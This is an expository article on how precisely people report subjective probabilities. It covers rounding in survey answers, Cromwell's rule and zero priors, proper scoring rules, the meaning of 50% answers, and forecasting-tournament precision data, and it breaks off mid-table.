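# How Precisely People Can Report Subjective Probabilities, and What an Answer of Zero Means

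## What is a subjective probability report, and why is zero a special answer?

A subjective probability is a number that states how confident a person is that something is true or will happen. Economists ask for these numbers in surveys, organisers of forecasting tournaments collect and score them, and psychologists use them to study how people reason. The answer is usually a percentage from 0 to 100. One person may answer 70% for rain tomorrow and another 40% without either being mistaken, since they may know different things. Probability theory allows any number in the range, to any number of decimal places, but whether people can use the range that finely is an empirical question. It matters most at the bottom of the scale, because many people answer exactly 0%, and 0 behaves quite differently mathematically from even the smallest positive probability.

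### Credences and reports

Philosophers call the confidence itself a credence. Titelbaum's *Precise Credences* defines credences as numerical degrees of confidence, which by custom run from 0 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had earlier equated a person's degree of belief in an event with the rate at which she would bet on it. Titelbaum points out that this definition fails when someone's betting varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* adds the case of a person who is very confident but turns down even a cheap bet because she hates the anxiety of gambling. So how a person bets is evidence of her credence but doesn't define it.

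Elicitation means asking a person for a credence in a set format. The British statistician Dennis Lindley describes one such format in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). He imagines a person comparing two gambles for the same prize. She wins the first if some event A is true, and the second if a ball drawn at random from an urn is white. If she is indifferent between the gambles when the urn holds *a* white balls and *b* black ones, her probability for A is a/(a + b). With 3 white balls in 100, that is 3%. Distinguishing 3% from 3.1% takes an urn of 1,000 balls and a person whose preference shifts when one black ball is replaced with a white one.

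In nearly all surveys, respondents report a probability by typing a number into a box or moving a slider. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) uses *p* for the probability a person has in mind and *x* for the one she announces. The two can differ for several reasons, the most ordinary of which is rounding. If people round to the nearest 5%, as *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020) explains, an analyst can infer from an answer of 5% only that *p* lies between 2.5% and 7.5%. By the same arithmetic, an answer of 0% could mean any *p* from 0% to 2.5%. In an experiment with a 100-point scale in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), participants rounded about 55% of their answers to the nearest 5.

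### Precision, calibration and repeatability

Probability reports can be judged on their precision, calibration and repeatability. Precision is how finely a person divides the probability scale. Calibration is how well the reports match what happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines a forecaster as calibrated if the events they put at 20% happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Repeatability is giving the same answer when asked the same question again, provided nothing relevant has changed.

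A forecast can easily have some of these properties without the others. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated and perfectly repeatable, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a particular day. Her colleague's forecasts, such as 12.7% and 63.4%, are precise, but the decimals are meaningless if it rains on half the days to which he gives about 13%.

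Rounding can also make a person's beliefs look steadier than they are. If her credence drifts between 11% and 14% from week to week, she will report 10% every time when rounding to the nearest 10, but might report 11% one week and 14% the next when asked for whole percentages. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experimental study of how people revise their estimates after hearing uninformative narrative clues, warns that noise in reporting can look like a revision of belief when the belief hasn't changed. A move from 0% to 2% could be a change of mind or the same credence reported as two different numbers.

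Calibration is unusually strict at zero. If events that a forecaster rates at 5% happen 6% of the time, the forecaster has done well by most standards. But events rated at 0% must never happen for the forecaster to be calibrated, and even one occurrence in ten thousand is too many.

### How evidence moves a credence

Bayes' rule says how a credence should change when evidence arrives. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. The credence in H before the evidence is the prior, P(H), and the credence afterwards is the posterior, P(H | E), which one reads as "the probability of H given E". In its ordinary form the rule is:

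P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The denominator adds up the two ways in which the evidence could have come about, with H true and with H false:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)

There is a second form that is easier to do in one's head. Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1:19. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Then:

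posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 5% chance that a pipe under her kitchen floor is leaking. She then finds a damp patch, which she thinks would appear with probability 80% if the pipe leaked and 10% if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19, which is a probability of 8/27, or just under 30%. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.04/0.135 ≈ 0.296.

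If she starts at 0% instead, her prior odds are 0:1, and multiplying them by 8 leaves them at 0:1. A plumber's camera showing water running from the joint might have a likelihood ratio of a million, but her odds would still be 0:1. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that no finite likelihood ratio can shift prior odds of zero. *Quantum probability updating from zero priors (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (Basieva, Pothos and colleagues, 2017) calls this the zero priors trap. Similarly, a person with a prior of 100% can never move below it.

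Odds of zero stay at zero only if the likelihood ratio is finite. If the evidence could not have occurred unless H were true, the ratio is infinite, and zero times infinity is undefined. The ordinary form of the rule fails too, because someone who gives H zero probability also gives that evidence zero probability, so the rule divides by zero. Titelbaum's formula for conditional credence applies only when the condition has a credence above zero, and philosophers have proposed ways to handle the other cases. But everyday evidence nearly always has some possible explanation other than H, however far-fetched, so its likelihood ratio is finite and a probability of zero stays at zero.

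If someone starts at one in a million rather than zero, evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million brings them to roughly even odds.

Log-odds show how different a tiny probability is from zero. The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so 50% sits at 0 and lower probabilities are negative. On this scale, Bayes' rule becomes addition instead of multiplication, and a person updates by adding the logarithm of the evidence's likelihood ratio to their starting log-odds. Equal steps in percentage points are unequal steps in log-odds. With natural logarithms, going from 50% to 51% is a move of 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% is a move of 0.70, more than seventeen times as far. Going from 1% to 0% is an infinite move, because the log-odds of 0 are minus infinity, yet an ordinary percentage slider shows it as the same width as every other one-point step. The only other infinite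 step is from 99% to 100%.

### Cromwell's rule

The usual axioms of probability allow a prior of zero for a matter of fact. A person with such a prior would hold to it against all possible evidence, which seemed "unreasonably rigid" to Lindley. He therefore proposed also requiring that, where a quantity can take only a finite set of values, no value should get probability zero. (Where the possibilities form a continuum, single points normally do have probability zero, so he asked instead that the probability density never be zero.) He suggested the name Cromwell's rule.

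The name refers to a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Scottish church on 3 August 1650. He asked whether everything its members said was infallibly in agreement with the Word of God, then begged them "in the bowels of Christ, think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's best-known illustration comes from a passage in his book *Making Decisions*, which Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces. He advises keeping a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gives it zero would be unmoved even if an army of astronauts came back with samples of the cheese. He aims the example at a decision-maker who thinks something cannot be true and so gives it a probability of zero, which is close to what a survey respondent does in typing 0 for an absurd-sounding event.

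A moderate report can also depend on a probability of zero given to something else. Lindley describes someone who is certain that a sequence of ones and zeros behaves like tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, this person still gives 50% to a one on the next place, because they gave zero probability to every hypothesis on which the chance is something other than a half. Lindley also noted that if one scientist gives zero probability to what another thinks possible, no experiment can bring them to agree.

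He exempted logic from the rule. For example, a long and accurate calculation can settle the millionth digit of pi, after which a probability of 0 or 1 is appropriate. Arbital notes that some people would apply the rule even there, because one could always have made a mistake. The rule is advice rather than a theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians still disagree about whether coherence requires a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every claim that could be true or false.

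### What a failed zero costs

Researchers who want to know how good a set of forecasts was need a score. Let x be the forecast as a number from 0 to 1, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the squared error, (x − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln(x) if the event happened and −ln(1 − x) if it did not. Both are penalties, so lower is better, and analysts average them over many forecasts. (Some authors reverse the sign of the logarithmic score, which makes a failed zero cost minus infinity instead of plus.)

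Both scores are proper, meaning that a person expects the smallest penalty when she announces exactly the probability she has in mind. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if she announces 0.6, and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of the squared error, she no longer has an incentive to be honest, because her expected penalty is 0.48 for announcing 0.6 and 0.47 for announcing 0.65. This is a particular problem at the bottom of the scale, where a badly chosen reward can lead people to report 0 without believing it. Under the plain distance, a person with a credence of 3% would expect a penalty of about 0.058 for reporting 3% and only 0.03 for reporting 0.

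The two proper scores part company when someone forecasts a very low probability and the event then happens:

| Forecast | Log-odds | Brier penalty if the event happens | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.9801 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001% | −13.8 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 1 | infinite |

If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, the Brier score assigns a penalty of 1, the largest possible, but the penalty for a 1% forecast would have been almost as large. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the 0% forecast is infinite, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however many later forecasts succeed. Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example in their comparison of four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's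 set ranked third on the Brier score, at 0.184, ahead of a set from Trinity College Dublin at 0.193, but it ranked last on the logarithmic score because its mean was infinite.

Researchers disagree about which treatment is fairer. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that the logarithmic score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to describe something extremely improbable as having zero probability. *The problem with the Brier score* criticizes the Brier score because it can rank a constant forecast of 0% above a rival forecast for an event that happens one time in ten. This criticism is correct, but it applies only when comparing forecasts that are already wrong. If the true chance is 10%, always forecasting 0% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1, and always forecasting 25% has 0.1125, but forecasting the true 10% beats both, at 0.09. *Ranking earthquake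 forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends choosing the score to suit the task, and using the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score where it matters to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

One compromise is to cap the logarithmic penalty, for instance by treating every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves by counterexample that a score with this floor is no longer proper. Below the floor, lowering the forecast doesn't increase the penalty if the event happens, and slightly reduces the penalty if it doesn't happen. The cap is meant to deal with answers of 0, but it encourages them, because anyone whose credence is under about 0.27% gets the best expected score by announcing 0.

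### Two readings of 0%

The discussion so far has taken a reported zero literally, to mean that the person believes the event is impossible. In Lindley's terms, she is indifferent between a free ticket that wins a prize if the event happens and a draw from an urn with no white balls, so the ticket is worth nothing to her. But 0% can also be shorthand for a small positive probability that she did not bother to spell out, or that the form gave her no convenient way to enter. In that case the ticket has a small value to her, and she would take it.

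Researchers have used 0% to mean either certainty that something is false or a probability at or near zero. In the questionnaire in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 0% means it is certain that something is not the case or will never occur. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for collecting large numbers of probabilities from medical experts. The verbal labels at its two extremes begin with "(almost)", so that the end points include very small and very large probabilities. When the instructions don't define zero, the reader can't tell from the number alone which meaning a respondent intended. Participants in a study by Basieva and colleagues first gave 0% to a suspect in a jewellery theft and later raised his probability, and the researchers concede that the zeros may be "shorthand for some small number".

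Whether a change from a reported 0% is reasonable depends on what probability the zero stood for. Suppose someone moves from 0% to 30% after hearing new evidence. If her zero stood for 1%, the move follows Bayes' rule when the evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 42, which one good clue might provide. If it stood for one in 100,000, the ratio must be about 43,000. If she meant exactly zero, no finite likelihood ratio permits the move, and she has broken Bayes' rule however sensible her new answer looks. An analyst who takes a rounded 0 literally will therefore count her as irrational even if she updated exactly as the rule requires.

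## How finely do people use a percentage scale?

The range of probabilities that an answer of 0% might represent depends on how coarsely the respondent rounds. Much of the evidence on rounding comes from the Health and Retirement Study (HRS), a survey of Americans aged 50 and over and their spouses, which the University of Michigan has run every two years since 1992. Each wave between 2002 and 2014 included 22 to 38 questions about the percent chance of future events, such as living to 75, moving into a nursing home, losing one's job, leaving an inheritance of at least $10,000, or mutual funds rising in value. Respondents could give any whole number from 0 to 100.

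The instructions define 0 as "absolutely no chance" and 100 as meaning that the event is "absolutely sure to happen", as quoted in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (Kleinjans and van Soest, 2010). From 1998 the interviewers added an example in which someone who thinks rain is very unlikely tomorrow might say 10%, and someone who thinks there is a very good chance of it might say 80%. Both numbers are multiples of ten, so the wording may encourage some of the rounding.

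### Tens, fives and single units

Twenty answers that are all multiples of ten are much better evidence of how a person rounds than a single answer of 40%, which might be a careful estimate. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) therefore examines each respondent's answers to all the probability questions in the 2006 wave together. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extends the work to the seven waves from 2002 to 2014 and reports much the same pattern in each. The table below gives their figures and sorts people by the finest answer they gave anywhere in a wave, so someone who used only tens apart from one answer of 35% counts under fives.

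| Finest answer the person gave | 2006, all questions | 2006, only the 12 questions common to every wave | Lowest and highest of the seven waves, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers at all | 2.5% | 2.7% | 0.9–2.5% |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9% | 7.2% | 1.9–2.9% |
| Only 0, 50 or 100 | 2.3% | 7.7% | 1.9–3.9% |
| Another multiple of 10 | 26.3% | 40.9% | 26.3–33.7% |
| A multiple of 5 | 51.3% | 33.6% | 42.7–51.3% |
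| A single unit from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 11.7% | 6.5% | 10.1–14.4% |
| Any other single unit | 3.9% | 1.4% | 2.2–4.2% |

Across all the questions in 2006, about half of the respondents used multiples of 5 but nothing finer, and another quarter used only multiples of 10. Nearly 16% gave at least one answer that wasn't a multiple of 5. Only about 4% used just 0, 50 and 100, so few people treat the scale as "no, maybe, yes".

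But these shares overstate how precisely people usually answer, because one fine answer among twenty is enough to put a person in a finer category. The column for the 12 common questions covers the same people in the same year, but with fewer chances to give a fine answer. In that column, the share who used single units falls by half, and the share who used only 0 and 100 nearly quadruples.

Individual answers are much coarser. When the HRS asked people for their chance of living to 75, 22% of the responses over the seven waves were 50 and 20% were 0 or 100. Another 39% were other multiples of ten, 8% were 25 or 75, and 5% were other multiples of five. Only 1.4% were any other number, and the remaining 4% gave no number. Such fine answers were most common when people were asked for their chance of paying more than $8,000 in medical expenses in the next year, but even there they made up only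 about 7% of responses. So most people answer a 101-point question on a scale of 11 or 21 points. A finer answer isn't necessarily better, and checking whether it is requires a record of outcomes, like the ones forecasting tournaments keep.

Rounding also varies from person to person. People with more education and higher scores on the survey's cognitive tests gave finer answers on every subject, and people over 80 gave coarser ones than people in their fifties. Some of these differences are large in relative terms. Giustinelli and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the rounding habits and used it to predict what percentage of white women with a bachelor's degree would use only 0, 50 and 100 for questions about their finances. The prediction was 4.4% for those over 80 with a cognitive score one standard deviation below the mean, and 0.4% for those in their fifties with a score one standard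 deviation above it.

It is less clear how fixed these habits are. From one wave to the next, 41% to 44% of respondents stayed in the same row of the table, judged on the 12 common questions, and 79% to 81% moved by no more than one row. Giustinelli and colleagues call this stability "remarkable", which seems too strong because most people are in two neighbouring rows, tens and fives, and would often land in the same row or the next one by chance. If people's rows in 2006 and 2008 were unrelated, then given the sizes of the rows, about 30% of people would still have stayed in the same row and about 70% would have moved by no more than one, compared with the actual 41% and 79%. So people do have rounding habits, but their answers in a single wave are a fairly poor guide to them.

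### Finer answers near the ends of the scale

Pooling the seven waves gives a much better guide because it provides an average of 107 answers per person. Giustinelli and colleagues first inspected charts of the answers from 100 randomly chosen respondents. Many seemed to round more coarsely in the middle of the scale than near the ends. They also used 25 and 75 more than other numbers ending in 5, perhaps because they thought of them as "1 in 4" and "3 in 4".

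Both patterns held in the full sample of about 28,000 people. The researchers called 0–24 and 76–100 the tails and 25–75 the centre, and worked out how each person rounded in each part. On personal finances, 61% of respondents rounded more finely in the tails than in the centre, and 3% did the reverse. The figures were 45% and 7% for health, and 40% and 6% for the general economy. Most of the others rounded to the same degree in both parts. Averaged over the three subjects, about half of respondents rounded more finely in the tails and about 5% rounded more finely in the centre.

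People may give finer answers in the tails partly because more of their beliefs lie there. Many of the finance questions concern events that respondents consider nearly certain or nearly impossible, such as receiving an inheritance within ten years. But answers to the question about mutual funds rising over the next year suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. On that question, people gave tens about equally often in the tails (18.5% of responses) and in the centre (19.3%), not counting 0, 50 and 100. Single units made up 0.8% of responses in the tails and 0.1% in the centre, although each part of the scale contains forty of them.

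Using finer numbers near the ends of the scale makes sense, because a percentage point there is a bigger step in log-odds than in the middle, so it takes more evidence to move an answer by one point. But people don't refine their answers nearly enough to make up for this, and the answers they use are still furthest apart in log-odds near the ends. If someone uses tens in the middle and fives at the bottom, her step from 40% to 50% is 0.41 in log-odds, and her step from 5% to 10% is 0.75. Even if she used single units at the very bottom, her step from 1% to 2% would be 0.70, which is still larger than the step from 40% to 50%.

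### From an answer to an interval

Manski and Molinari proposed replacing each answer in the 2006 data with the range of credences the person might have rounded to that answer. The later study refined their method, which has two stages.

The first stage infers a rounding habit for each person, separately for the tails and the centre and for each of the three subjects. It starts with the finest unit. If at least two of a person's answers in the tails of the finance questions aren't multiples of 5, the method treats her as rounding to single units there. If not, it checks for two answers that are multiples of 5 or finer, then for two that are multiples of 10 or finer, and so on. A single answer is enough if she also gave one at least as fine on another subject.

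Manski and Molinari had required only one fine answer. The change guards against overestimating how finely a person reports her credence, which is the worse mistake because her credence may then lie outside her interval, invalidating the analysis. Underestimating it makes the interval wider than necessary, but the interval still contains her credence.

The second stage draws an interval around each answer that extends half a rounding unit on either side but stops at 0 and 100. Suppose a woman answers five questions about her finances with 0, 10, 20, 40 and 70. She has given two nonzero multiples of 10 in the tails (10 and 20) and two in the centre (40 and 70), so the method treats her as rounding to the nearest 10 in both. If her 10% was the chance of losing her job next year, it becomes an interval from 5% to 15%.

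Suppose a man answers 0, 3, 10, 30, 60 and 98. His 3 and 98 count as two single-unit answers in the tails, so the method takes his tail answers at face value, and his 10% stays 10%. In the centre he used only multiples of ten, so his 60% becomes an interval from 55% to 65%. The original method did not distinguish between the tails and the centre. In an example from Giustinelli and colleagues, a person answers 5, 30, 60 and 85. The original method would treat her as rounding to fives everywhere and turn her 60% into an interval from 57.5% to 62.5%. The newer method widens it to 55% to 65%, because she used fives only near the ends.

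The method turns the woman's 0% into an interval from 0% to 5%, which leaves room for her to update on new evidence, but it keeps the man's 0% at exactly zero because he rounds to single units. That is too strict, because someone who rounds to the nearest whole percent would also answer 0 for a credence of 0.4%, which evidence can still change. The shortcut hardly matters for an economist who wants to know the average chance of working past 62. But anyone who used these intervals to decide whether people can revise a zero would wrongly conclude that only the most careful respondents can't.

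At the other extreme, if a person only uses 0, 50 and 100, her zero is read as an interval of 0% to 25%. For someone who has never given an answer in the centre on any subject, the interval is 0% to 50%. The two-answer rule can also produce odd results. If a respondent who uses fives answers 2% once, that answer is read as 0% to 4.5%, although she presumably had a reason for choosing 2 over 0 or 5.

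The resulting intervals are often wide. For answers in the 2014 wave about the chance of living to 75, 7% of the intervals had a width of zero, 28% were five points wide, 43% were ten points wide, and nearly 8% covered half the scale. People were more precise about the chance of working full time after 62, where 21% of the intervals had a width of zero.

Treating rounded answers as exact can hide a real difference between people or exaggerate a small one. Giustinelli and colleagues illustrate both errors with two people who round to the nearest 25%. If one thinks she has a 40% chance of living past 75 and the other thinks 60%, both answer 50%, and an analyst who sees them working different hours will look for a cause other than their expectations. If they instead think 37% and 38%, they answer 25% and 50%, and the analyst mistakes a difference of one percentage point for a large one.

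The method assumes that a person's answer is near her credence. It turns a 50% from someone who rounds to tens into an interval from 45% to 55%. But if she said 50% because she had no idea, her credence might be far outside that interval, or she might have no definite credence.

### What people mean by 50%

Researchers have studied the use of 50 as shorthand more than that of any other number. On most HRS questions about health and the economy, around a fifth of responses are exactly 50. Surveys about rare misfortunes gave the first sign that some of these responses don't mean 50%. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) noticed that people estimating the risk of dying from breast cancer or from smoking gave more 50s than seemed appropriate for such unlikely events. In two studies comparing response formats, the surplus disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit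 options instead of supplying their own number. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that some people use 50 on an open-ended scale for the phrase "fifty–fifty", meaning that they have no idea. The result is hard to explain if the surplus 50s were sincere estimates, since printing a set of options shouldn't change how dangerous someone thinks smoking is. In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) then examined what makes the surplus larger or smaller.

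Researchers can also ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or didn't know the chances. The researchers expected people to say "don't know" more often after answering 50% than after giving other numbers, especially if they had little education or numeracy. In the HRS, people who answer 50% on their chance of living to 75 get a similar follow-up question about whether they think living and dying are about equally likely or are "just unsure about the chances". Hudomiet and Willis (2012) report in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* that about two-thirds choose "just unsure". They also regard answers of 0 and 100 as signs of uncertainty.

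The two-thirds figure doesn't prove that those people had no estimate. Someone can be unsure about her chances and still think 50% is the best single number for them. The follow-up also goes only to people who answered 50, so we can't know how many of those who said 30% or 80% would have called themselves unsure if asked.

Kleinjans and van Soest reached a different conclusion without asking people what they meant. They modelled each answer that 14,584 people gave to four HRS questions between 1994 and 2006 as the result of two steps. First, a person declines to answer, says 50 to express complete uncertainty, or decides to report her probability. If she reports it, she then rounds it to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

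The model uses answers elsewhere on the scale to separate 50s that come from rounding from 50s that express uncertainty. A person who rounds to the nearest 50 reports anything under 25% as 0 and anything over 75% as 100. If this kind of rounding produced most of the 50s, there should also be many answers of 0 and 100. When there is a tall spike at 50 but few answers at the ends, rounding can't explain the spike, and the model attributes the excess to people expressing uncertainty. For each question, the table compares the share of people who answered 50% in the most recent wave with the share that the model attributes to complete uncertainty.

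| Question | Answered 50% | "Don't know" 50s, by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will your health limit your work in the next 10 years? | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| Will you work full time after 62? | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Will you leave an inheritance of $10,000 or more? | 6.7% | under 0.1% |
| Will you receive an inheritance in the next 10 years? | 3.9% | 0.5% |

Kleinjans and van Soest say that rounding explains almost all of the 50s on three of the four questions. That is fair for the two inheritance questions, but rounding leaves nearly a third of the 50s unexplained on the question about working after 62. On the health question, uncertainty accounts for about 70% of the 50s, which is close to the two-thirds of people who said they were "just unsure" about living to 75. Both of these questions are about one's own body years ahead, so the two findings conflict less than they first appear to.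 People seem to say "fifty–fifty" when they can't tell what will happen to them, and they seldom need to when asked whether they own something worth leaving to their children.

"Rounding" and "don't know" are also less different than they sound. Rounding in this model includes rounding to the nearest 50, which accounts for an estimated 16% of responses on leaving an inheritance and 11% on working after 62. A 50 of this kind could stand for anything from 25% to 75%, so the analyst learns little except that the person has ruled out the extremes. In the model, people who tend not to answer a question at all also tend to give "don't know" 50s, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.97 depending on the question. This fits the idea that, for some respondents, 50% is a politer way of declining to answer.

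Removing the 50s from a dataset wouldn't remove all the uninformative answers, though. *What can we learn from the fifties?*, a study of expectations surveys, found that 50s make up at most 70% of the answers it identified as uninformative. The rest, at least 30%, were other numbers that wouldn't look suspicious.

Kowalski and Perrin (2024), in *I have to pick a percentage now*, analysed 20 interviews from a 2006 pilot for the American National Election Studies, in which respondents explained how they had chosen their answers. They argue that researchers should separate what a person wants to convey with "neither" or a mid-scale answer from the reasoning that led to it, since people use the same option for quite different purposes. Survey researchers have called such options a "dumping ground" for people who are indifferent, unsure, ambivalent or unwilling to answer. Twenty interviews are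 too few to establish how common each of these is, but they make it unlikely that a single explanation covers every answer of 50.

The experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026) suggests that people also sometimes replace an estimate they already had with 50%. Participants repeatedly stated the probability that one of two suspects was behind a series of thefts, and earned money for accuracy. They knew how likely each type of clue was if either suspect was guilty. Some clues were equally likely in both cases, so they gave no reason to change the answer. Many participants went back to exactly 50% after such a clue, even when they had strongly favoured one suspect a moment earlier. A rule combining roughly Bayesian updating with such resets best described 37% of participants. That share fell to 22% when the researchers replaced the story with draws of coloured balls from an urn, and to 9% when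 they kept the story but told participants when a round had brought no new information.

The participants had all the probabilities they needed, so ignorance of them can't explain these 50s. People seem to have asked themselves which suspect the latest clue favoured, found that it favoured neither, and answered "fifty–fifty" about the clue instead of the case. It's hard to tell from the reports alone whether their underlying credence also moved. Either way, a person's 50% may be a poor guide to what she would have said a minute earlier.

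### Two reasons to round

Manski and Molinari distinguished two reasons people might round. One is to make communication easier. A woman who thinks she has a 63% chance of working past 62 may say 60% because the extra digit seems fussy. The other is to convey partial knowledge. Another woman may say 60% because she can tell only that the chance is between 50% and 70%, and no number in that range seems better to her than the rest. Asking for more digits would get a better answer from the first woman, but the second would have to make them up.

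The two women give the same answers, so no amount of this kind of survey data can be used to distinguish between them. Giustinelli and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume the first motive, where the person has a definite credence behind every number, but point out that their method also works for people with only a range in mind, provided the interval it assigns covers that whole range.

In a different survey, the American Life Panel, Manski and Molinari followed up on people's answers by asking what range of probabilities they had in mind. Hudomiet and Willis report that about half of the respondents described their answers as exact, and the rest gave ranges that averaged 18 points wide. People who had answered 50% didn't give clearly wider ranges than people who had given answers such as 10% or 15%. This is some evidence against the view that 50% means "no idea", since someone with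 no idea should give a range covering most of the scale.

Hudomiet and Willis rightly doubt that "exact" is easy to interpret. A person might say it because she has a precise credence, because she didn't round the number she reported, or because she doesn't want to reopen the question. So few respondents use anything finer than multiples of five that we shouldn't conclude that half of all respondents have credences accurate to the percentage point.

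The ranges from the other half are easier to use, and wider than the interval method allows. That method gives a person who rounds to tens an interval ten points wide, or five points wide if her answer is 0. A range of 18 points doesn't fit inside either, so the method probably still makes the beliefs of many people with partial knowledge look more precise than they are. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting respondents choose between giving a single number and a range, so that an analyst needn't infer the width from their answers to other questions.

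## Do the finer digits in a forecast carry information?

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic test of whether finer forecasts are more accurate. It used 888,328 tournament forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015.

The forecasters were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a research team in a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They answered questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. On average, they made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. GJP randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour of probability training. Each year it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters".

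The study addressed a dispute among intelligence analysts, who usually express uncertainty in words. Critics of numerical estimates argue that numbers make judgments look more precise than they are, and that an analyst who says 70% instead of 60% is only reporting a stronger gut feeling. GJP forecasters used the scale more finely than HRS respondents did. Multiples of ten made up 49% of their forecasts and other multiples of five another 25%. About a quarter were finer still, but this doesn't show that the extra digits carried information, because people can write 37% without being able to tell it from 40%.

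### Scoring, rounding and scoring again

Friedman and colleagues calculated the Brier scores of the original forecasts. They then divided the probability scale into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated the scores again. They measured the loss from rounding as the percentage increase in the Brier score.

The bin counts match the ways analysts express uncertainty. Seven bins, each about 14 percentage points wide, correspond to a list of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to verbs such as "we judge", from which a reader learns little more than that something is probably true.

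Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, for a Brier penalty of 0.01. Rounding to seven bins changes her forecast to 7.1% and lowers the penalty to 0.005. Rounding to three bins changes it to 16.7% and raises the penalty to 0.028, and rounding to two bins changes it to 25% and raises the penalty to 0.063. If the event had happened, the seven-bin forecast would have received the largest penalty of the four.

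One forecast therefore proves nothing, and the comparison needs many. If events that she puts at 10% happen 10% of the time, her average penalty is 0.09, and rounding to some other number *r* adds (0.10 − *r*)². The same arithmetic gives the expected loss for any calibrated forecast:

| Calibrated forecast | Average penalty before rounding | Loss with 7 bins | Loss with 3 bins | Loss with 2 bins |
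|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 25% |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 13% | 110% | 270% |

Friedman and colleagues averaged the scores within each question before calculating the percentage loss, so that each question counted once. This was sensible because a thousand forecasts on one election share a single outcome.

### What rounding cost the forecasters

The table gives the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

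| Group | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained people in teams | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Two or three bins are clearly too few for anyone. Most people lose very little with seven bins. The mean loss for all forecasters is 1.9%, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, although the median loss is.

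Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to two bins, 25% and 75%, raised their Brier scores by a mean of 562%. This figure is an average of the percentage rises on separate questions, and the questions on which superforecasters were almost perfect dominate it. If they all give 3% to something that doesn't happen, for example, rounding raises the penalty from 0.0009 to 0.0625, a rise of more than 6,800%. Their average Brier score of 0.093 can't have risen by 562%, because that would take it to about 0.62, and rounding to 25% or 75% never produces a penalty above 0.5625.

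An earlier draft of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), excluded four questions from its analysis of the easiest forecasts because every superforecaster had answered 0 on them, and any increase from a perfect score is infinite in percentage terms. The medians are a better guide, and they still show superforecasters losing far more than other people.

### Where the losses are largest

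Friedman and colleagues also measured the loss from rounding to seven bins separately for each part of the scale. They treated a 90% forecast that something will happen as a 10% forecast that it won't, so the two halves of the scale give the same figures. Medians are again in brackets.

| Original forecast | Superforecasters | All forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 85.8% (32.2%) | 3.4% (−0.5%) |
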